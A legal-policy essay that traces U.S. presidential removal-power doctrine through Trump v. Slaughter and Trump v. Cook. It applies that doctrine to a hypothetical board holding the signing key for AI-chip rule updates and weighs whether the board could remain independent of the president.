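In Myers v. United States (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an 1876 statute that required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster. Woodrow Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that nobody can execute the laws alone, so a president must be able to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". The case was only about the Senate's veto, but Taft's reasoning would have covered almost any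 limit on dismissals.

Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935) made an exception. Franklin Roosevelt wanted an FTC that would support his New Deal, so he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without alleging inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor and called the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", because the agency filled in the details of a statute, reported to Congress and advised courts on remedies. It reasoned that a commissioner who exercised "no part of the executive power" did not have to answer to the president. This description did not fully fit the FTC even in 1935, when the agency could already investigate companies and bring charges against them.

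In Wiener v. United States (1958), the Court applied the exception to the War Claims Commission, which decided compensation claims from Americans imprisoned or interned during the Second World War. The commission's statute contained no removal protection, but Justice Felix Frankfurter inferred it because the commission's work was judicial.

### How the exception shrank, 1988–2021

Morrison v. Olson (1988) was the last big victory for removal protection. Congress had created an independent counsel to investigate crimes by senior officials, and only the Attorney General could dismiss the counsel, and only for good cause. The Court upheld this 7–1. Chief Justice William Rehnquist set aside the "quasi" labels and asked whether the restriction kept the president from doing his constitutional duty. He thought it did not, partly because the counsel was an inferior officer, meaning one who works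 under a higher official. Commissioners and cabinet secretaries, who have no superior except the president, are principal officers. But Rehnquist conceded in a footnote that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive "at least to some degree", which undercut the Court's original reason for protecting Humphrey.

The Court's next three decisions favored presidential removal power. Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (2010) concerned a board that supervises auditors. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could dismiss SEC members only for cause too. The Court rejected this double layer of protection.

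In Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2020), the Supreme Court struck down removal protection for an agency with a single head. It described only two remaining exceptions to the president's removal power: expert bodies with several members that "do not wield substantial executive power", and inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The example board has five members, but its power to stop a company's data centre would have made it hard to fit the first exception.

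Collins v. Yellen (2021) applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees two giant mortgage companies and also had a single director. The agency's defenders argued that it had narrower powers than the consumer bureau, but the Court refused to weigh the importance of an agency's powers. It also held that the agency's past decisions were not void merely because its director was unlawfully protected from removal. Anyone who wanted a decision undone had to show that the protection had harmed them. A chip owner therefore could not escape an update just by proving that the board's removal clause was unconstitutional.

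### The interim orders of 2025

In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on unfair labour practices. Soon afterwards he dismissed Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals against dismissal. District judges reinstated both. Michigan Public's *Appeals court rules Trump can fire board members of independent agencies* (2025) reported in late March that a panel of the appeals court in Washington had voted 2–1 to let the dismissals stand. On 7 April the full appeals court put both women back, reasoning that only the Supreme Court could overturn Humphrey's Executor, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court reinstates board members Trump fired* (2025).

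In May the Supreme Court removed them again while their cases continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the order's central point, that the government would probably show that the labour board exercised "considerable executive power". The justices also thought the government would suffer more from a dismissed officer who went on using executive power than a wrongly dismissed officer would suffer from being kept out. That comparison leaves out third parties, such as a company that might lose its licence once the officer was gone.

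The appeals court ruled against Wilcox and Harris on the merits on 5 December 2025, three days before the Supreme Court heard Slaughter's case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law professors' blog, noted that Judge Gregory Katsas had offered the justices a way in his opinion to uphold Slaughter's dismissal without formally overruling Humphrey's Executor, but they did not take it.

### What the Court decided in Slaughter

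In January 2025 the FTC had two Republican and three Democratic members. Trump named a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, gave up her seat, as is customary. In March he dismissed the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". That left only the two Republicans, and the FTC had two members when the Court ruled in June 2026. All three Democrats were gone about two months after Trump took office, whereas a president who waits for terms to end needs almost three years at best to fill a third seat.

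An update needs three votes on the example board, so a president with only two allies would still have to fill a seat. The wait would depend on how quickly the Senate confirmed someone and no longer on when members' terms ended.

The vote was 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the text of Article II, which gives the executive power to one person, the president. He argued that officials who help carry out the laws are using the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them to be responsible for what they do. The founders had considered an executive council but chose a single president, partly because voters can't tell whom to blame when a committee makes a mistake.

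Roberts's main historical evidence was the Decision of 1789, a debate in the first Congress about the new Department of Foreign Affairs. A draft bill said that the department's head was "to be removable by the President". James Madison's allies feared this wording would imply that Congress was granting a power the president already had. The House replaced it with a clause on who would keep the department's papers "whenever" the president removed its head, implying that the power already existed. Roberts concluded that the removal power comes from the Constitution and that Congress can no more limit it than it can limit the power to pardon.

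He then presented the later cases as a long retreat from Humphrey's Executor. He wrote that the case now supported only the point that an agency with no executive power at all might not have to answer to the president. "If anything more is left of Humphrey's," he wrote, "we overrule it."

The Supreme Court named three powers of the FTC that are executive, and the example board would have close equivalents of at least two.

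| Power | At the FTC | On the example board |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Defines which business practices are unfair or deceptive | Signs a ruleset that limits what every chip can run |
| In-house adjudication | Orders a company to comply, sometimes under threat of fines, before any court has heard the case | Refuses a company an operating licence |
| Lawsuits | Sues companies for penalties and refunds | Undecided, as Congress has not said whether the board has its own lawyers |

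The first row would probably be enough to invalidate the board's removal protection. Roberts wrote that an agency that carries out a statute against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". A signed ruleset does this more directly than an FTC rule, because the chip enforces it without a further order. The Congressional Research Service likewise concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of commissions that exercise such power from removal.

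Roberts contrasted these powers with investigating and reporting to assist Congress. A board that only collected verification reports from chip owners and passed them to legislators might therefore keep its removal protection. But it could not change what a chip may do, so creating such a board would not settle who should hold the signing key.

### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Congress of 1789 was debating whether the president needed the Senate's consent to dismiss someone, and that no version of the bill would have settled whether Congress could limit the grounds for dismissal. She cited Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar whose work the majority also used. He wrote in 2006 that the 1789 decision "did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority" to modify the removal power.

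Roberts answered that the two questions are the same, because Congress cannot limit a power that the Constitution grants. He assumed that the Constitution grants the power in a form that Congress may not regulate, which is what the two sides disagree about. The dissent seems to have the better evidence on what the House debated in 1789.

Sotomayor's other main argument was historical practice. Congress protected the members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, in 1887. It later created dozens of similar bodies, with the approval of more than a dozen presidents and, from 1935, the Court. Roberts pointed out that the Court had struck down the legislative veto in 1983, although Congress had written nearly 300 such provisions into law over 50 years. These provisions let Congress, or sometimes a single chamber, cancel an executive decision without passing a law. Sotomayor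 thought the comparison failed because the legislative veto broke explicit constitutional rules on how Congress makes laws, whereas the Constitution has no explicit rule on presidential dismissals.

The part of the dissent closest to the worry about chips is its explanation of why Congress wanted these protections. Without them, Sotomayor wrote, agencies could be "turned against political enemies with one hand" and used to reward allies with the other. She also saw that the remaining safeguards would weaken. A rule that reserves seats for the opposition does little if the president can dismiss the people who fill them.

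Roberts disputed that such agencies were ever independent. He quoted an earlier opinion and a 2001 article by Kagan, now one of the dissenters, to argue that insulating an agency from the president makes it more dependent on Congress. This argument has some force for the example board, because Congress would control its budget unless it were funded by fees, and a committee chair could summon its members and press them to license a company from his state. But a committee cannot dismiss a member or sign an update, and legislators from two parties would find it harder to coordinate an abuse in secret than one president would. Roberts gave no examples of commissions giving in to Congress. Even if he is right, someone who fears a president more than a committee might still prefer an agency that depends more on Congress.

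### Gorsuch's concurrence

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with all of Roberts's opinion, but he may have given the best account of its dangers. Congress gave independent agencies great power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed that presidents could not control them. The agencies keep those powers after the decision, but the president now controls them all. Gorsuch imagined a company out of favour with the White House. Even if it survived an investigation by the communications regulator, it might then face an FTC rule against one of its trade practices, a case before the workplace safety agency, and prosecution for a new crime announced by the SEC. A chip board would add the power to stop the company's computers.

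He also gave a real example of pressure on a critic. In September 2025 the chairman of the FCC, which licenses broadcasters, objected to a late-night host's remarks and suggested that the agency would have more work to do if broadcasting companies did not act. An operating licence for chips would give a regulator the same kind of leverage over an AI company or its cloud provider.

Gorsuch doubted that Congress could easily take such powers back. It can delegate a power by simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it will veto the repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. He called this a ratchet. For a chip statute, this means Congress can most safely limit the board's powers before granting them.

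Gorsuch's own remedy was for courts to limit what Congress may delegate. Judges could strike down a statute that leaves the real lawmaking to an agency, or require clear permission from Congress for any extraordinary power. A statute that told the board to license chips "in the public interest" would then be open to challenge, while one that listed the forbidden computations would be safer. This could protect chip owners even if the president controlled every board member. But it would take effect only when a court ruled, and Gorsuch conceded that the Court has sometimes avoided enforcing the ban on delegating legislative power.

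### The board would keep its key

When a court finds one clause of a statute unconstitutional, it must decide whether the rest can remain in force, a question lawyers call severability. In removal cases, the Supreme Court has struck down the removal protection and left the agency in place. The auditors' board continued to work after 2010, and so did the consumer bureau after 2020, when seven justices agreed on that remedy.

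Severability was not at issue in Slaughter, but Roberts mentioned this practice in a footnote. The FTC still administers about 80 statutes. The example board would likewise keep its update authority, custody of the signing key and quarterly schedule. The courts would remove only the clause meant to keep these powers from the president, even though Congress had granted them on that condition.

Sotomayor suggested the opposite remedy: a court could remove the powers that are too executive for a protected commission and leave the protection in place. The example board might then keep its independence but lose the power to refuse licences. The majority did not adopt this remedy, so a drafter could not count on it.

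Congress could instead provide in the statute that update authority ends if a court strikes down the removal protection. In a 2020 case about automated phone calls, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for three justices that courts should normally follow a clause of this kind. But a president who disliked chip regulation could use the clause to end it, by dismissing one member and waiting for the lawsuit. The clause would also end only the legal authority, while the key would still exist and every chip would still accept updates signed with it.

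### Would a lower-ranking custodian be safer?

Five of the six justices in the majority, all but Clarence Thomas, joined a part of the opinion that left some questions open. They did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court, which lie outside the regular federal judiciary, from removal. They also distinguished the Federal Reserve, whose removal protection the Court upheld the same day in Trump v. Cook. The opinion did not settle the position of inferior officers and career civil servants either. Congress might therefore try giving custody of the key to an official below the board whom the president could not dismiss directly.

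In United States v. Perkins (1886), the Supreme Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict that officer's removal. The Navy had discharged a cadet engineer to save money, without the finding of failure or misconduct that a statute required.

The first judge to consider the question after Slaughter followed Perkins. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the case of Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency, whom the administration dismissed in February 2025. She supervised about 450 employees and a budget of roughly $45 billion. The government argued that Perkins covers only officers with limited duties and no administrative authority, a phrase from Seila Law. Judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected this argument in July 2026 and held that her protection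 did not stop the president from doing his constitutional duty.

A November ruling concerns an official whose position is more like a key custodian's. The director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, works under the head of a media agency, but by statute a separate bipartisan board of seven must approve the director's removal. The agency's leaders tried to dismiss the director, Michael Abramowitz, without the board's approval. In *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Judge Pillard (2026), writing for a unanimous panel of the appeals court in Washington, held that the statute was constitutional and the dismissal illegal. She reasoned that the president controls the director indirectly, through the board.

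In practice, the president cannot currently use that control. Trump removed six of the board's seven members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum, so nobody can lawfully dismiss Abramowitz until the Senate confirms new members. In Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Adler asks what use it is to control a board that cannot act. He expects the administration to take the case to the Supreme Court.

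Other courts are considering the same claim about lower-ranking employees. In June the full Federal Circuit, the court that reviews most civil service appeals, agreed to hear a challenge to dismissals that the administration had based directly on Article II. Wagner (2026), in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, notes that the court's judges rarely all sit together. Fisk, Rosenblum and Shaw (2026) argue in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Scholars*, filed with that court, that civil service protections have deep historical roots. George Chuzi, a lawyer for dismissed employees, sees a trend in their favor. In *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* (Chuzi, 2026), he points to the Comans case and a similar ruling for Maurene Comey, a former federal prosecutor.

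So for now, an inferior officer is safer from dismissal than a commissioner. But protection against dismissal does not include a right to refuse orders, so such an officer might still be unable to keep the key from the president. Baker and colleagues defend Perkins by arguing that inferior officers may have job protection because a principal officer can override their decisions and the president can dismiss the principal officer. If the custodian refused the board's order to sign a partisan update, the board could treat the refusal as neglect of duty, which is a lawful cause for dismissal.

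In United States v. Arthrex (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges had too much authority for inferior officers because no superior could review their decisions, so it let the head of the patent office review those decisions. If Congress gave the custodian an unreviewable veto, the same problem would arise. A court would probably either let the board overrule the custodian or treat the custodian as a principal officer, whom the president could dismiss at will.

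An engineer who only runs the signing machine would probably not be an officer, because officers exercise "significant authority" under federal law and someone who signs whatever the board has approved exercises hardly any. The engineer would be an ordinary civil servant, with statutory protection against arbitrary dismissal but even less right than an officer to refuse an order.

That protection has also become harder to use. Civil servants normally have to appeal first to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president may now dismiss. The day after Slaughter, the Supreme Court declined to hear Harris's appeal. The board's two remaining members have ruled that they have no jurisdiction when the president dismisses someone whom the agency can describe as an inferior officer. Comans could go straight to a judge only because the government relied on Article II alone. If it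 had accused her of misconduct, she would probably have had to start at the board.

Presidents can also move posts out of the ordinary civil service by classifying them as policy work. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule opened tens of thousands more positions to this reclassification. The post of custodian of a key that controls the country's AI chips would be an obvious candidate for it.

A protected custodian can still delay an improper update. If the board refuses to order the update, the president has to replace the board's majority before anyone can lawfully overrule or dismiss the custodian, and the Senate may be slow to confirm the replacements or refuse to. If the president already has a majority on the board, the custodian's job protection adds very little.

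### Litigation takes longer than an update

Trump dismissed Slaughter in March 2025, and she lost her case about fifteen months later, in June 2026. The example board would have issued five quarterly updates in that time. Slaughter returned to office only briefly, in July and September 2025, after lower courts ordered her reinstatement and before higher courts blocked it. On 22 September the Supreme Court suspended the order reinstating her. It also agreed to take the case before the appeals court had decided it, so the dispute lasted about fifteen months even on an accelerated timetable.

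Other cases took about as long. The table counts only complete three-month periods between the dismissal, or the attempt at one, and the ruling.

| Official | Dismissal | Ruling | Quarterly updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphrey, FTC | October 1933 | Supreme Court, May 1935: won | 6 |
| Wilcox, labour board | January 2025 | Appeals court, December 2025: lost | 3 |
| Comans, disaster agency | February 2025 | District court, July 2026: won | 5 |
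| Slaughter, FTC | March 2025 | Supreme Court, June 2026: lost | 5 |
| Abramowitz, Voice of America | August 2025 (attempted) | Appeals court, November 2026: won | 4 |

Even officials who won their removal cases might not have been able to protect a signing key. Humphrey died before he won, and his estate received only money. Abramowitz had a court order in his favour from the start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blocks US Officials From Firing Voice of America Director* (2025) reported on 28 August, and the appeals court refused an emergency request to suspend it. Yet when he won again more than fourteen months later, *Voice of America director was fired illegally by former head Kari Lake* (Owen, 2026) reported that he was "eager to get back to work". A judge can preserve an official's title without restoring the official's access to the office or the signing machine.

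A president could hurt a company without winning in court. If a friendly board majority withheld a single update, the company's licence would lapse and its machines would stop within three months. A judgment a year later could not restore the lost training runs or customers, so who sits on the board while the case is pending matters more than who finally wins. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the president decide who sits on the board during that time.

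The company could sue over its own licence without waiting for a dismissed member's case, and could ask a judge for an emergency order, perhaps within weeks. This would usually be the better remedy, but the judge would need evidence that the refusal was partisan, and the board would still have to obey and sign.

Changing the update interval would not solve this problem. Aarne and Petrie would start with monthly updates, and at that rate about fifteen would have passed before Slaughter's case ended. An interval longer than fifteen months would have allowed a final judgment before the next scheduled update, but a dangerous flaw in the rules could then go uncorrected for just as long.

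## The Federal Reserve exception and whether a chip authority could claim it

On the day it decided Slaughter, the Supreme Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which allows Congress to require that a president have cause before dismissing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the case as the only exception so far to Slaughter's general rule. If the exception extended to AI chips, the example board could keep its legal independence. The Court's reasoning makes that unlikely for a new board, and probably also unlikely for the Federal Reserve itself if Congress gave it the signing key.

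### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Joe Biden appointed Lisa Cook to the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in 2022 and a year later nominated her for a full term, which runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter online accusing her of mortgage fraud. The president has been able to dismiss the agency's director at will since Collins v. Yellen.

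The accusation concerned two mortgages that Cook took out 14 days apart in the summer of 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve. One was for $203,000 on a property in Michigan and the other for $540,000 on a property in Georgia. She allegedly said in each agreement that the property would be her principal residence, which often gets a borrower a lower interest rate.

Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump wrote online that "Cook must resign, now!!!" Five days later he sent her a letter of dismissal "for cause", the only ground the Federal Reserve Act allows. Cook sued, and on 9 September a district judge ordered the Federal Reserve to let her stay while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, but the Court refused by 5 votes to 4 on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson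 joined it.

The judge's order kept Cook in her seat for nearly all of the ten months between the letter and the ruling. On the example board's schedule, she could have voted on three quarterly updates in that time. Slaughter, by contrast, was out of office for almost all of her case.

### What the Court required of the president

The government argued that only the president could judge whether he had cause. Roberts agreed that only the president can decide to dismiss a governor, unless Congress impeaches, but held that judges can review whether the president's reason counts as "cause".

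The two sides disagreed about how strong the reason for removing a governor must be. The government would have accepted any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence", though not a mere disagreement over policy. Cook would have accepted only poor performance in office or ineligibility for it. The Supreme Court rejected both definitions and required "a substantial threshold". Judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. They should then ask whether it shows that the governor is unfit or the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. Roberts feared that under a weaker rule any mistake could become a pretext for removal, and that governors would remember this when they voted.

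If such a rule protected a chip authority, secretly owning shares in a chip company would be much stronger cause for removing a member than a questionable mortgage. Refusing to sign a partisan update would not be cause, because even the government conceded that a president may not dismiss a Fed governor over policy.

Before dismissing a governor, the president must also explain the evidence to them, give them a way to respond and set a deadline for the response. An exchange of letters is enough, and the governor has no right to meet the president. Trump's post met none of these conditions. The conditions offer modest protection, since a president can meet them within weeks and need not be persuaded by the reply. They are useful mainly because they force the president to state a charge that a court can later examine.

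The last dispute was over who holds the office during the lawsuit. The government said that a court could at most award back pay at the end, even if the president had dismissed someone for no reason. Roberts replied that a judge may keep a governor in office in the meantime if the governor meets the usual conditions for a temporary order, including a good chance of winning. Most members of the example board would fail that condition, because the removal protection they rely on is unconstitutional under Slaughter.

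### What the Court left open

The Court did not decide whether Trump may dismiss Cook. It had no findings of fact and had not seen the mortgage documents. It did not fully define "cause" or rule out that mortgage fraud could qualify. Cook had also argued that the Constitution entitled her to a hearing, but Roberts relied on the statute alone.

Roberts read the judge's order as leaving Trump free to try again after giving Cook a chance to respond, and Trump soon began to do so. ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) reported on 7 August that the White House had demanded a response from her and that the allegations remained unproven. CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reported that the White House had told her the president was considering dismissing her. The new attempt therefore began by giving Cook the chance to respond that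 she had not been given in the earlier one. If Trump fires her, the courts will have to decide whether the alleged fraud is serious enough, and close enough to a governor's duties, to count as cause.

### Why the Federal Reserve is exempt

Roberts based the exemption on history that begins before the Constitution. In 1780 George Washington warned Congress that the collapse of its paper money might cause a mutiny in the army. Congress responded by creating the Bank of North America. The government owned part of the bank, but its directors answered only to private shareholders. Roberts wrote that Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands". Economists later made a similar argument for delegating monetary policy.

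The First Bank of the United States followed in 1791. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed it, wanted "a private not a public Direction", because he thought even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin the bank's credit. Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816, and the president could appoint and remove only five of its 25 directors. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832. The country then had no central bank for about 80 years and went through five major financial panics. The last, in 1907, brought down about 130 banks, and Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later.

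The Federal Reserve is far more powerful than the early banks, but Roberts did not think that mattered. He thought the Fed only had to be consistent with the principle behind those banks, which he took to be that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy.

The Court also gave weight to two features of the Federal Reserve's structure. Commercial banks own the 12 regional Reserve Banks, whose representatives vote alongside the governors on monetary policy, and the Federal Reserve sets its own budget without needing money from Congress. Roberts used these features mainly to explain why "cause" must be a demanding standard, and relied on the early banks to uphold the removal protection as constitutional. He did not strictly separate structure from history, and a 2025 order had combined them by calling the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with a distinct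 historical tradition. But history seems to matter more. Kavanaugh's separate opinion called the tradition of central bank independence the most important point for constitutional purposes.

Kavanaugh also worried that if the Court had left the question open after Slaughter, people might have wondered whether the president could dismiss several governors at once, and that even a short period of doubt could have caused turmoil in the world economy.

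### The objections to the exception

Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down the protection. He argued that the early banks were no precedent because they had no governmental power. Those banks did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or lend to them in a crisis. Hamilton had defended the First Bank by saying that its rules would concern only "the disposition of its own property".

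The Federal Reserve Board, by contrast, makes rules for private banks and can fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements. It also caps fees on debit-card payments and can ban individuals from working in banking. Thomas added that the people who designed the Federal Reserve did not see themselves as continuing an American tradition. Paul Warburg, whom he calls its architect, admired Germany's central bank and wrote in 1907 that American banking was about as advanced as Europe's had been in the time of the Medicis.

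Roberts answered that the early banks did have a regulating role, as a "watchdog" over state-chartered banks. But a bank can discipline its competitors by demanding payment on their notes, as any creditor could, whereas only a public authority can fine them. Thomas has the stronger argument about powers, and Roberts did not deny that the governors now exercise some executive power.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the Court should not have decided the point, because the government had expressly declined to challenge the protection and so nobody had argued the question properly. She also saw a "serious tension" with Slaughter, and asked how history could support "both a categorical rule and a carveout". She asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers have the link to monetary policy that might justify the exception, whether any that lack it are safe only because they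 already exist, and whether history might justify other exceptions. She noted that the Court did not answer these questions.

Sotomayor joined the majority in Cook and accepts that Federal Reserve governors may have protection from removal, but she would extend the same protection to most commissions. In Slaughter, she objected that the majority's "ad hoc historical exceptions" showed it did not apply its own theory of presidential power consistently.

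Only Roberts and Kavanaugh accept both the general rule and the exception for the Federal Reserve. The other three justices in the Cook majority dissented in Slaughter. With the present justices, a chip board could probably count on those three but would need two more votes. Roberts and Kavanaugh have tied their support for the exception to monetary policy, and Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett all voted against Cook.

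### The argument against the example board

The case against the board's removal protection has four premises:

1. The board's updates bind private chip owners.
2. Binding private parties under a statute is executive power.
3. The president must be able to dismiss anyone who leads an agency with executive power, unless a historical tradition exempts it.
4. No founding-era tradition exempts the control of chips.

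If all four are true, the president may dismiss the board's members at will. A defender of the board has to reject at least one of the four, or redesign the board so that one is no longer true.

The example board's updates are binding. A body that only checked and reported how owners used their chips, while the Commerce Department signed the updates, would bind nobody, so it could probably keep its protection.

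Such a body would help somewhat against executive capture. If the law required the Commerce Department to hand over every ruleset and licence, members the president could not dismiss could reveal that a critic's licence had lapsed while a friend's had not. But they could not stop this favouritism, and a president could withhold the records. Congress also could not save the example board simply by calling its updates recommendations. If a chip stops working when its current permission expires, its owner has to accept the next update, whatever the statute calls it.

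In Slaughter the Supreme Court recognised that some public bodies have no executive power. It relied partly on Buckley v. Valeo, the 1976 Federal Election Commission case, which distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that merely help Congress to legislate. Roberts also pointed out that Congress has chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University without giving them any of the president's power.

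Buckley's category supports the reporting body, but the category may be narrow. The Court mentioned the FTC's investigations alongside its enforcement work, and Thomas lists examining private books among the Federal Reserve's executive powers. A reporting body would therefore be safest if chip owners sent their records voluntarily or if Congress demanded them with its own subpoenas. If the body could fine an owner who refused, it would itself be enforcing the law. Signing a ruleset or refusing a licence is well outside the category, because both change what an owner may do.

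A more promising exception may be one that Slaughter left undecided, for the judges of tribunals such as the Tax Court. Sotomayor doubts that the majority can explain this exception, since it also holds that agencies use executive power when they decide cases. If the exception survives, Congress could create a tribunal whose judges the president could not remove at will, to hear appeals from companies refused a licence. The tribunal could order the board to grant a licence but could not sign one itself, and it could help a company only after the board had refused it.

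**Must the president be able to dismiss the members?** The best historical objection is that Congress, in the first years of the republic, put people whom the president could not dismiss on executive bodies. The Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt, consisted of three cabinet officers, the vice president and the chief justice. The chief justice also sat on the Mint Board, which Congress created in 1792. Sotomayor argued that the president's control over these bodies was therefore incomplete and that Congress had accepted this from the start.

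Roberts replied that cabinet members, whom the president could dismiss at any time, made up most of both bodies. He also thought that the president could have removed the chief justice or vice president from the commission, though not from their main office. Sotomayor found no evidence that this had ever happened. Even if the president could have removed the chief justice from the commission, he could not have appointed another chief justice to the empty seat. Roberts saw no constitutional problem with leaving the seat empty, because the president would still be responsible for the remaining members.

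The reply about removing the chief justice is speculative, but the point about the number of protected members is strong. Three of the Sinking Fund Commission's five members served at the president's pleasure, so he could control a majority. An equivalent chip board would have two protected members and three whom the president could dismiss. If three votes are enough to approve an update, the two protected members could object to a partisan update but not block it. The Mint Board also resembles the reporting body more than the example board, since its members met once a year to supervise a test of the metal in the country's coins.

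Sotomayor's third example was a three-member commission that settled the states' accounts from the Revolutionary War. Its decisions were final, and Hamilton called its members "distinct and Independant Officers". She read their fixed term as protection from dismissal. Roberts answered that Hamilton meant they were independent of the Treasury, and that the statute did not limit the president's power to remove them. Either way, the commission dealt with debts between governments and did not regulate private businesses.

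Cook is the clearest evidence that some officials with executive power may be protected from removal. It helps the example board only if the board can also claim a tradition.

The absence of computers in 1791 does not by itself prevent a chip authority from claiming a founding-era tradition. Roberts wrote that the central bank need not be "trapped in amber", and the Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for early analogues when it judges other agencies. A defender of the board would describe the principle behind the early banks broadly, saying that governments should not directly control a power they will be tempted to misuse for short-term gain. Authority over chip updates fits that description very well.

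In Slaughter, the Court refused to protect the FTC, even though the agency can sue a company or order it to change its business. The principle behind the Federal Reserve exception therefore contradicts Slaughter if it is broad enough to include chips, and leaves chips out if it covers only monetary policy. A chip authority's board would need a principle between the two, supported by historical examples.

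The closest early examples seem to support presidential control. In 1790 the First Congress required a licence to trade with Native American tribes and let the president, rather than an independent body, make the rules for licensed traders. The example board would also regulate private businesses by licence.

Under current law, the argument against the board succeeds. Its historically weakest step is the claim that the president must always be able to dismiss people who use executive power, but six justices have just endorsed that claim. Congress can avoid the argument's conclusion only by giving the protected body less to do.

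### Copying the Federal Reserve

Congress might instead try to imitate the features the Court found distinctive. It could create privately owned regional chip authorities, give their representatives votes on the national rules, and fund the system with fees.

| Feature | Federal Reserve | Example board | Copy for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding-era predecessor | First and Second Banks | None | None |
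| Private regional bodies | 12 Reserve Banks | None | Possible |
| Their representatives vote on policy | Yes, on monetary policy | No | Possible |
| Sets its own budget | Yes | Undecided | Possible |

A chip authority that copied the Fed's structure would still lack a predecessor, the feature Roberts and Kavanaugh relied on most. It would also create a new danger, because the natural owners of its regional bodies would be the companies that buy most of the chips. Commercial banks have some influence over interest rates through the Reserve Banks, but a change in the national rate affects all of them. An AI company with a vote on licences could help shut down a particular competitor, and a president could win the company's vote by promising to favour its licence applications.

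Thomas's account of the First Bank suggests that Congress could instead charter a corporation that owned AI chips and rented out their use, if the bank lacked governmental power because it dealt only with its own property. The corporation's directors would answer to private shareholders, and it would set conditions for its customers as any landlord might. Such a corporation has a better historical basis than a regulator with private owners.

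But the corporation would control only its own chips. Companies that disliked its conditions could buy chips elsewhere, unless Congress banned private ownership of advanced AI chips. After Slaughter, the president could dismiss whoever enforced that ban against private parties. The corporation would also have a monopoly over its customers' computing, so its directors would be worth capturing even if the president could not remove them.

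### Giving the key to the Federal Reserve itself

The remaining option is for Congress to give update authority to an existing protected institution, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. The Board has three advantages that no new commission could combine: the Court has upheld the governors' protection from removal, the Board does not depend on Congress for its budget, and a president who waits for terms to end needs six to eight years to appoint a majority.

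Roberts seems to have anticipated proposals of this kind. He wrote in a footnote that the Court was upholding the Federal Reserve "as currently structured and with its existing enforcement authorities". The Court did not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

The exception therefore appears to cover the Federal Reserve's existing non-monetary powers, including its power over debit-card fees. Roberts did not explain why those powers qualify, which is what Barrett meant when she asked whether they were "grandfathered in". The exception might not cover new powers. The footnote does not forbid them, but the three Slaughter dissenters would need two more votes to uphold a chip power, and the footnote's author would be one of the more likely justices to provide one.

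A supporter of the plan would have a weak argument for connecting chips with monetary policy. The Federal Reserve has a statutory duty to promote maximum employment and stable prices, and AI may affect both, but so do oil drilling and farming. A test that let the Federal Reserve regulate those would exclude almost nothing. A rule for the chips that banks use to run payments would be closer to its existing work, but it would not reach the companies that train the most powerful models, which are the main reason for having update authority.

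The private element would also be missing if the Board of Governors controlled chips. The Board, which supervises banks and would be the natural place for chip rules, consists of seven presidential appointees. Representatives of the Reserve Banks vote on monetary policy in a separate body, the Federal Open Market Committee. Congress could give that committee control of chips, but then officials chosen to set interest rates, some of whom answer to private banks, would decide which AI models a company may train.

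The plan could also weaken the governors' existing protection. Suppose that the president demands that the Board let a rival company's licence lapse. The governors refuse, and he dismisses four of them, saying that Slaughter applies because chip rules bind private parties and have little to do with money. A court would have three main options:

- It could extend the Cook exception to chips, which the footnote discourages.
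- It could take the chip power away from the Federal Reserve and leave the governors protected.
- It could strike down the governors' protection, as it has done at other agencies, and so give the president control of interest rates as well.

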